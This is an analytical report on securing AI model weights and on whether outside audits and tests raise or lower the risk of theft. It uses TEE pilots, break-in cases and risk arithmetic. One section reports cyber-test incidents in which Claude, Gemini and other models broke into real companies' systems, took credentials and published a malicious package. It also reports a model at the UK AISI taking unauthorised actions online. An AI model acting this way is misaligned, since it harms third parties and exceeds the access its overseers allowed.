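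The files were not secret. Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and the institute used five rows from a public set of biology questions. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. The pilot shows that two organisations could agree on a joint test and carry it out, but nobody tried to steal anything from the TEE. The nonprofit OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not achieved the main aim of protecting both sides' real secrets.

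Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 by using a real proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Testers ran unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The system could also let each side hide parts of its code by restricting those parts to a list of simple operations that can't send data out of the TEE.

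This is better evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence about the safety of weights in another company's building. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the pilot mainly tested whether the TEE could hide the testers' questions from Google. The pilot also used one of Google's smaller models on an H100. The largest models run across many connected GPUs, and the 2024 team warned that communication between them could reveal information about a model. Everyone who wrote the technical report worked for an organisation that took part.

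Some audits would need access to a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells TEE services, worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a design that lets auditors record and alter those calculations. The design limits and monitors what auditors can take out, because detailed results could reveal part of the model. Government interest is also growing. The US standards agency NIST has agreed to use OpenMined's software in its research on evaluating AI.

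### Proposals for stronger hardware

Several proposals aim to fix the weaknesses of current TEEs, especially against people with physical access to the machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secrets stored inside, including the key for signing reports, and could optionally disable the chip permanently.

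The second processor could encrypt weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only devices the developer has approved could read them. A developer might approve 5,000 devices at known sites. A thief who copied the encrypted file to any other machine could not use it. The devices could also prove broader facts, such as that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount.

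Petrie and colleagues want the designs to be open to inspection and the supply chain to satisfy every party, so that rival states will trust the devices. A chip's owner could also accept rules that the chip enforces, and a group of states could control those rules. Whoever controls the rules would have considerable power, because the devices could stop a chip from running if its owner didn't install the latest update.

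In April 2025 this existed only as a design. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible and thought companies could develop the main components in the coming years, but they expected early versions to compromise on security. The protected mode on GPUs did not then support work spread across several GPUs, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based partly on 18 interviews, considered how states could check one another's compliance with a treaty. States would have to confirm that the AI work others declared followed the rules, and that nobody was hiding large amounts of other work. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one need not defeat the whole system:

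| Layer | What it would contribute | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Basic versions common; protection against tampering and dishonest suppliers unsolved |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | Not ready; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Signs of work that nobody declared | Not ready; technical problems unsolved |
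| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know of a violation | Could start soon; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon; staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence that a state doesn't want to reveal | Already in use; other states can't easily check the findings |

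Baker and colleagues expected states to be able to bypass the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Their plan is also aimed at work done on thousands of chips over several months. It could help to find an undeclared data centre, which attestation can't do, but a criminal running a stolen model on a few machines would probably go unnoticed.

The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* includes a more specialised proposal, a tamper-proof module for storing and protecting weights. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields helped rank the priorities. TEEs for weights and other sensitive parts of AI systems came fourth in importance, and the secure module came eighth. Irregular, which helped design Anthropic's TEE system, employs three of the agenda's authors, though RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

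The module's high ranking shows that the experts thought it would be valuable, not that anyone could build it soon. The agenda calls on developers to implement TEEs, which they can already buy, but engineers still have to design the module. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh, one place above the module, and auditors can work on them without waiting for new chips.

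## Whether outside checking raises the risk of theft

Each outsider who examines a developer's evidence is another person a thief could steal it from. Those who favour confidentiality argue that outsiders should therefore be kept away. Supporters of audits reply that outsiders find weaknesses the developer has missed, and that fixing these prevents more thefts than the audit makes possible. Both effects exist, and the two sides disagree about which is larger.

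A checker can help a thief in several ways:

- The company may create accounts for the checker. Anyone who steals the passwords can log in too.
- The checker's laptops may contain diagrams and interview notes, and the company can't monitor those laptops as it does its own.
- An audit report collects in one place weaknesses that a thief would otherwise have to find one by one.
- A thief can bribe, threaten or deceive the checker's staff as well as the developer's.
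- One firm may audit several rival developers, so a single break-in could expose them all.

Sharing an auditor doesn't necessarily make the average developer less safe. Suppose each audit firm has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. If five developers use five separate firms, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one developer's secrets leak. If they share a firm, the chance is 1%, but a break-in exposes all five at once. The expected number of exposed developers is the same in both cases. In practice, a shared firm would be a more tempting target, though it could also afford better defences.

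The checker is also rarely the first outsider to see a company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with penetration testers (people hired to break into a network), financial auditors and potential buyers. An audit of weight protection therefore adds one more firm to that group, and the added risk depends mainly on the access that firm gets.

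### Forms of access, ranked by added risk

| Form of access, from least to most added risk | What a thief could get through the checker |
|---|---|
| Reading selected documents on the company's premises and devices | Whatever the checker remembers |
| Sending questions to a model | Use of the model until the company closes the account |
| Receiving confidential documents | The documents, for as long as the checker keeps copies |
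| Logging in remotely to read settings and logs | An up-to-date view of the defences |
| Attacking the system with permission | Methods that work, and perhaps an open connection |
| Holding a copy of the weights | The model itself |

This order is a judgement, based mainly on whether a thief could act remotely and whether the company could withdraw the access afterwards. The content also matters, since a document listing every unfixed security gap could be more useful to a thief than a login to routine logs.

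Outside testers of models mostly have the second form of access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share a single connection with a usage cap. Testers dislike the cap, but it would slow a thief trying to collect enough answers to train a rival model. Reviewers of written safety cases have the third form, as METR (2026) did when it read Anthropic's unredacted report on sabotage by its models.

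A company can often replace a riskier form of access with a safer one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse records too sensitive for auditors to read and give the auditors a summary. A tester who needs to examine the model's inner workings could do so in a secure enclave instead of receiving the weights.

### How outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, and offered it only to selected organisations. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum started using it without permission.

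SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarised Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. It used data from a breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training company that works with AI developers, to help work out where the model was. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group used Mythos regularly. It reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that it wouldn't be noticed. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

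Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* later called the case a breach of Anthropic's systems, which goes further than Anthropic's statement. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased models.

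If the case happened as described, it is direct evidence that outsiders can get in through an evaluator's account. It also illustrates how thieves can combine leaks from two suppliers. Getting in apparently required both the contractor's login and a clue to the model's location.

However, these reports describe people using a model, not copying its weights. Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the account, but it would have no way to recall stolen weights. The contractor needed an account to test the model, but an auditor who examines how a company protects its weights doesn't need one.

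Evaluators were also a small part of the group with access. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across about 40 invited companies could use Mythos, and thought a leak was almost inevitable. If he is right, keeping evaluators out would have removed only one of many possible routes to a leak. Lindner also inferred that China must already have access, but he offered no direct evidence.

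### Tests in which models reached real companies

The security company Irregular also tests how well models can hack. In one type of test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off many of the model's safeguards for these tests to measure what it could do without them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how some tests reached real companies. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to a total of three organisations.

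In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic later raised its count from three incidents to four. The same partner built the tests involved in all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

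Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced the main incident to one scenario that the company had run for several customers.

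In these containment failures, models got out of a test area and harmed third parties, but nobody stole a model. Anthropic said the tests ran on separate equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and that no model copied itself out. Irregular said it had no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but no published account contradicts them. The incidents are therefore not evidence that Irregular put anyone's weights at risk.

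They do raise doubts about how quickly a checker would notice a theft. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until late July. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Irregular explained that its logs are full of simulated attacks, which makes a real one hard to spot. The same might be true of a human intruder on those machines.

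The incidents also show that one checker's mistake can affect several companies. The same scenario affected several competing developers because they had all hired the same specialist, Irregular. If Irregular had instead held diagrams of their networks, a similar mistake could have exposed several of them at once.

Developers may have made mistakes more likely by giving outside testers too little time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests involving thousands of runs, and some testers told Axios that they now get days when they used to get weeks. A developer could reduce this risk by sending its models to testers earlier.

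Both companies have since tightened their rules. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August, Reuters reported. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking. Government testers can also lose control of a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

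### Break-ins at an auditor, a tester and a regulator

Cases from other industries come closer to the leak that AI developers fear. In September 2017 the Guardian reported that hackers had broken into the email system of Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accountancy firms, which also sells security advice. According to the newspaper, they used an administrator's account that required only a password. Deloitte had discovered the attack that March and said that it had affected very few clients. Email is a serious weak point for any auditor, because staff may discuss a client's problems by email long before they write a report.

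In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that an attacker, which it believed was working for a state, had stolen the tools its red teams used to test customers' defences. FireEye said none of the tools exploited a previously unknown flaw, and it published more than 300 countermeasures so that others could block them. The attacker had also looked for information about FireEye's government customers, though the company had found no evidence that data had left the systems where it kept customer records. The attacker had entered through a tampered update to software from another company, SolarWinds. While investigating the breach, FireEye discovered a much larger spying campaign that had reached several US government agencies without their noticing. A skilled checker can therefore be a target and also be the first to discover an attack.

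The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a more direct leak. In 2016 hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR, the online system through which companies must file their financial reports. The SEC disclosed the intrusion in September 2017 and sued nine defendants in January 2019, alleging that they had made at least $4.1 million by trading on at least 157 stolen earnings announcements before they were published. But EDGAR has to accept filings from thousands of companies over the internet, while a regulator holding a few AI developers' security plans could keep them on computers with no outside connection.

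These cases show that even professional checkers can be robbed. They are weak evidence of how often it happens, since they are well known because something went wrong. Estimating the frequency would also require counting the audits and tests that leaked nothing.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in the next year. Fixing the weaknesses found by an audit reduces that risk to 7.5%, but the audit also adds a 0.5-percentage-point risk that leaked evidence leads to a theft. The total risk is then about 8%, which is still lower than before the audit. The audit would increase the total risk only if the leak risk were above about 2.5 points.

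In general, let *p* be the risk without an audit, *f* the fraction of it that the repairs remove, and *l* the risk added by leaks. The audit reduces the total risk if

*l* < *f* × *p*.

| Risk without an audit | Fraction removed by repairs | Break-even leak risk | Total risk with a leak risk of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 points | 8% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 points | 10% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.5 points | 2% |
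| 1% | 25% | 0.25 points | 1.25% |

An audit is therefore most useful to a developer with serious weaknesses that it is willing to repair. If the developer ignored the findings, its risk of theft would rise from 10% to 10.5%. A developer with excellent defences gains less from an audit and should be stricter about what the auditor takes away.

The leak risk is the chance that the evidence leaks multiplied by the chance that the leak leads to a theft that would not otherwise have happened. If these are 5% and 10%, the leak risk is 0.5 percentage points. If the second chance stays at 10%, a quarter of audits like the one in the first row would have to leak each year to cancel out the audit's benefit, which seems too high for a careful firm. But if half of all leaks led to such a theft, a 5% chance of a leak would be enough to cancel it out.

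The total can also hide an increase in the risk from one kind of thief. Suppose that 6 points of the original 10 come from criminals and 4 from states. The repairs cut the criminals' share to 3.5 points and don't affect the states' share, but the auditor's notes leak only to states and add 0.5 points to theirs. The total still falls to 8%, while the risk from states rises from 4% to 4.5%. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists buying a model from criminals would accept this audit, but someone more worried about a rival government might reject it unless the auditors read everything on site.

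The risk of theft is probably the best remaining argument against outside checks. The leading developers appear to be at or near SL3, so auditors should still find weaknesses that criminals could use, and having auditors read documents on site keeps the risk of a leak low. Fixing those weaknesses may do less to stop the most capable states, which also have more to gain from the auditors' notes.

### The missing measurements

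Nobody has published a measurement of the 10% risk, the reduction to 7.5% or the 0.5 percentage points. RAND's estimates for particular attacks don't give the yearly chance of losing the weights.

A confidential register of thefts and serious attempts would help estimate the first number. It would have to include thefts that injured nobody, which California's law leaves out, and it would still miss any the developer never noticed.

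A red team could measure the benefit of repairs by attacking a decoy before and after the repairs, with the same budget each time. If it succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts before and 6 of 20 after, the success rate would have fallen by a quarter. But such a small difference could easily be due to chance, so the testers would need many more attempts or results from several companies.

Audit and testing firms could supply the data on leaks by reporting how many jobs they had done and every breach that exposed a client's weaknesses. About 600 jobs in a row without a leak would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a leak was below 0.5% per job. AI developers alone won't commission that many audits for years, but firms that test ordinary company networks may already have the records.

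## What a passed audit or a failed attack shows

An outside check is worth its risk only if people can learn something from the result about how safe the weights are. Supporters of audits treat a good result as evidence that a developer's defences work. Sceptics reply that the checkers may have looked in the wrong place, or lacked a real thief's skill and money.

A red team that reaches the weights refutes the claim that no such team can, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the claim, because another team might succeed later. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues more generally that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

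If nobody can establish that a system is secure, nobody can show that a particular protection is unnecessary, because that would require showing that the system would be secure without it. In a talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley concluded that there are many ways to argue for adding a protection but no possible observation that supports removing one. RAND's list for SL3 already has 262 controls. An auditor who has to check every control has less time to look for weaknesses that the list omits.

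Herley's argument is about certainty, so failed attacks can still be evidence that a break-in is unlikely. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attacks failed and who made them.

### The arithmetic of failed attacks

Suppose that every attempt on the weights has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

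*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the chance of success per attempt | Chance that a thief with that success rate gets in within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

Ten failed attacks in a row can't rule out a success rate at which a thief with ten attempts would almost certainly get in. Testing with more attacks gives better evidence, but it is expensive. The criminal syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop spend up to $1 million on an operation, so 30 attempts with that budget each could cost $30 million.

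Real attempts are also rarely independent. Suppose two teams make five attempts each, and neither team knows how to attack the server that holds the decryption keys. Each team's later attempts then fail for the same reason as its first, so the ten attempts provide little more evidence than two. Two independent failures give a 95% upper confidence bound of 78% on the success rate.

A red team usually stops after a few weeks, but a state agency can keep trying for years, using what it learned from failed attempts and waiting for an administrator to make a mistake. Its chance of success may therefore rise with each attempt.

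The testers must also have capabilities similar to the attacker's. RAND's highest class of attacker has 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can threaten an engineer's family, which no company would let a red team do. It can also tamper with equipment before a supplier delivers it, or use software flaws that nobody else has discovered, which few companies could pay a red team to do.

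A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the red team is more capable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a state agency could take a developer's weights. Suppose also that a very capable red team would succeed 60% of the time if the agency could take the weights, and never otherwise. After one failed test, the reader should lower the 50% estimate to about 29%. If a much weaker red team would succeed only 10% of the time even when the agency could take the weights, the same failure should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

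Years without a known theft are even weaker evidence, since nobody knows how many thieves tried. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and think many similar cases are probably not public. Suppose one company has a 20% chance of losing its weights each year and another has a 2% chance. If each notices half of all thefts and announces half of those it notices, the first has an 86% chance of getting through three years without announcing a theft and the second has a 98.5% chance, so a clean public record does little to show which company is more secure.

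### Accurate audits that mislead

An auditor can write a report that is accurate in every detail and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and warn that auditors can easily examine what is simplest to read instead of what matters most for risk.

Testers can mistakenly check only the public service and overlook the storage that holds the weights. They can also wrongly assume that one system or site represents them all. An audit of the best-known model could miss a preview that a partner is testing, or a version running in a data centre that a customer controls.

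Suppose each of five sites independently has a 10% chance of a serious gap. If an auditor clears one site, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of the other four has one, and a thief can choose which site to attack.

A third error is to rely on an outdated finding. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can go out of date "within days or weeks". A report on the two-person rule that was correct when finished on Friday could mislead readers by Monday if an engineer then opened an emergency account and forgot to close it.

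Protections that work separately may also fail in combination. An auditor could confirm that engineers need two approvals to read the weights and that the backup software makes a copy every night, and pass both controls. But if one administrator can restore a backup to another machine without approval, that person can read the weights there without the two approvals. A signed hardware report wouldn't reveal this either, since it covers only the machine that signed it.

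Published results may also look better than the company's usual practice. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for security, but a reader of the final report can't tell how many failures the auditor first found. The auditor could publish that number without describing the failures.

### Certificates, breaches and the Delve allegations

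In 2014 the chief executive of the American retailer Target said that the company had been certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard since September 2013. By the end of 2013, thieves had exposed the card details of 40 million customers, according to *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?* (Liu, 2020). Perhaps the assessor missed a weakness, or perhaps Target stopped meeting the standard soon afterwards. Either way, customers who relied on the certificate that winter were wrong to feel safe. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a company can suffer a very large theft soon after being certified.

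A company can pass a thorough security audit and still be breached. In *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, Schoenfeld (2020) studied large American companies that commission SOC audits, the family that includes SOC 2. These companies paid about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees, enough for roughly 3,000 hours of work. Amazon's auditor examined 92 controls that Amazon had identified as critical to its cloud service. But Schoenfeld notes that SOC audits "do not guarantee against data breaches" and that audit firms typically can't be held liable for breaches. An audit firm that misses a weakness therefore mainly risks damage to its reputation.

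In 2026, anonymous former customers of the compliance start-up Delve accused it of fabricating audit reports for hundreds of clients. Writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, they based the accusation on a leaked spreadsheet. Corporate Compliance Insights reported their claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. They also alleged that the company hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures that nobody had implemented.

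Delve disputed parts of the allegations, and the matter was unresolved when Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* discussed it. The similarity of the reports is also open to interpretation, because honest auditors reuse standard wording. Identical test results from companies with different systems would be much harder to explain. *The Delve Scandal* suggests, for example, that readers should be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents.

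A customer with only one of the 494 reports could not have seen the pattern, which was visible only when many reports were compared. This supports the proposal for a body that inspects AI auditors, since its staff could compare an auditor's work across clients without publishing any of it.

### Do audited companies suffer fewer breaches?

Liu's study offers some evidence that inspecting auditors helps. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gave audit firms their first inspections in different years. Using data on listed companies from 2004 to 2016, Liu compared clients of auditors that had already been inspected with clients of auditors still waiting for their first inspection.

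About 2% of companies had a breach in a given year. After their auditor's first inspection, clients were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have one, a reduction of about 20%. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual 5%, and came mainly from small auditors. In a separate test, Liu found that after an auditor failed with one client, its other clients had fewer breaches. Both results suggest that more careful auditing reduces breaches. But these were financial auditors, who examine computer systems to check that a company's accounts are reliable, so the results don't show that a security certificate has the same effect.

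The effect of security spending is hard to measure because companies often spend more after an attack. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, found this pattern in a compulsory government survey of Israeli companies in 2020 and 2021. In the raw data, companies with more protections reported more incidents, which made the protections look harmful.

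To separate cause from effect, the study used the companies' answers about a 2017 government security directive. It treated full compliance as a sign that a company was probably vigilant before the year covered by the survey, and used this to estimate the effect of having more protections. The sample was the 993 companies that knew of the directive. Among the companies most at risk, six basic measures, including software updates and two-factor login, reduced the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

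This is a large effect, but "incident" included attempted attacks that the company had to deal with as well as successful ones. Companies that follow government advice may also be more careful in ways the survey didn't record. Gandal and colleagues measured the protections that companies said they had, which an auditor might not have confirmed. They drew no conclusions about which protections matter most, so RAND can't use their study to shorten its list.

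There is less evidence about certificates themselves. Gandal and colleagues cite research on Norwegian electricity grid operators that found ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security. The UK government reported that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic protections, made 92% fewer insurance claims. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the figure to the insurer whose free cover comes with the certificate. Organisations that seek a certificate may already be more careful than others, so the scheme may explain only part of the difference.

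None of these studies measured thefts of model weights, and most of the companies in them probably faced ordinary criminals more often than foreign intelligence agencies. The studies give a developer reason to expect that basic protections and careful auditors will prevent some break-ins, but almost no evidence about the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

### Claims that expire when attackers improve

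A claim that a developer's security can stop a certain class of attacker can become false even if the developer changes nothing. RAND defines these classes largely by the attacker's people, time and money. If AI lets one person do the work of a team, an attacker with a small budget may gain abilities that RAND associated with a larger budget.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence of how quickly these abilities are improving. It had built a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the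 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The average is more informative than the three successes. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts and never finished, but by the arithmetic above, ten failures can't rule out a success rate of 26%. Mythos Preview's rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Tech Jacks Solutions reported second-hand that Mythos Preview had reached six successes out of ten by May, but the site couldn't open AISI's page to confirm this.

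The simulated network was easier to attack than a leading AI developer's should be. It had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview could steal a developer's weights.

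Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which may delay its use by criminals, but anyone can download the weights of some other models. AISI later found that one of these, GLM-5.2, got as far through the same network as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. If this gap were typical, defenders would have about half a year after a new hacking ability appeared in a closed model before criminals could run a model with the same ability on their own machines. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a claim about stopping criminal groups should last for months rather than years.

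How quickly a claim expires also depends on what it is about. Better hacking tools don't affect a claim that a company requires two people to approve access to its weights, but they can invalidate a claim that this rule and the company's other defences are enough to stop ten criminals with $1 million. To renew the second kind of claim, an auditor would have to repeat the attack with the best tools then available, even if no setting had changed.

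### The argument that audits catch carelessness

Supporters of audits can accept most of these limits and still argue that an audit can be useful without proving that a company could stop a foreign state. It can find forgotten copies of the weights, emergency accounts left open and outdated software. If such carelessness causes most losses, audits will prevent many of them even though they miss the cleverest attacks.

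Some of Liu's data support this reply. Hacking and malware by outsiders accounted for only about a quarter of the breaches. The rest included lost devices, files sent to the wrong person, payment card fraud and deliberate misuse by people with legitimate access. Better auditing was followed by a slightly larger fall in these other breaches than in hacking, though Liu warned that this might be because there were more non-hacking breaches to study.

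But many of these breaches exposed customer or employee information, which a company can lose when a laptop goes missing. Model weights are too large for most staff to carry by accident, and a thief who takes them probably targeted them. Accidents may therefore cause a smaller share of weight thefts than of ordinary data breaches.

A deliberate thief can still exploit careless mistakes. In response to its Mythos Preview results, AISI recommended the basic measures of regular updates, strict access control and thorough logging. As AI makes it easier to search a network for mistakes, forgotten accounts become more dangerous and audits that find them become more useful. But finding them doesn't help against an attacker who can get in without exploiting a mistake.

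Counting thefts at AI developers won't show whether better auditing reduces breaches. If better auditing cut the yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1.6%, as in Liu's study, researchers would need about 17,000 company-years of data with better auditing and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Five AI developers provide only five company-years of data each year.

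Researchers could learn more quickly by planting faults. Before an audit, a few of the company's staff could hide 20 harmless faults in the defences around a decoy file. Ten would be careless mistakes, such as an unlisted backup, and ten would be subtle flaws that only a skilled attacker could use. If the auditors found nine of the careless mistakes but only two of the subtle flaws, that would be good evidence that audits catch carelessness, and readers would know that a passed audit could easily miss subtle flaws.

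This would still not show which kind of fault thieves use. Independent investigators would have to examine every known theft and serious attempt to determine whether an ordinary audit would have found the weakness in time. If 15 of the first 20 cases began with an old password or a forgotten copy, the supporters would have a strong case. If most began with a bribed engineer or a previously unknown software flaw, a passed audit would be much less reassuring.
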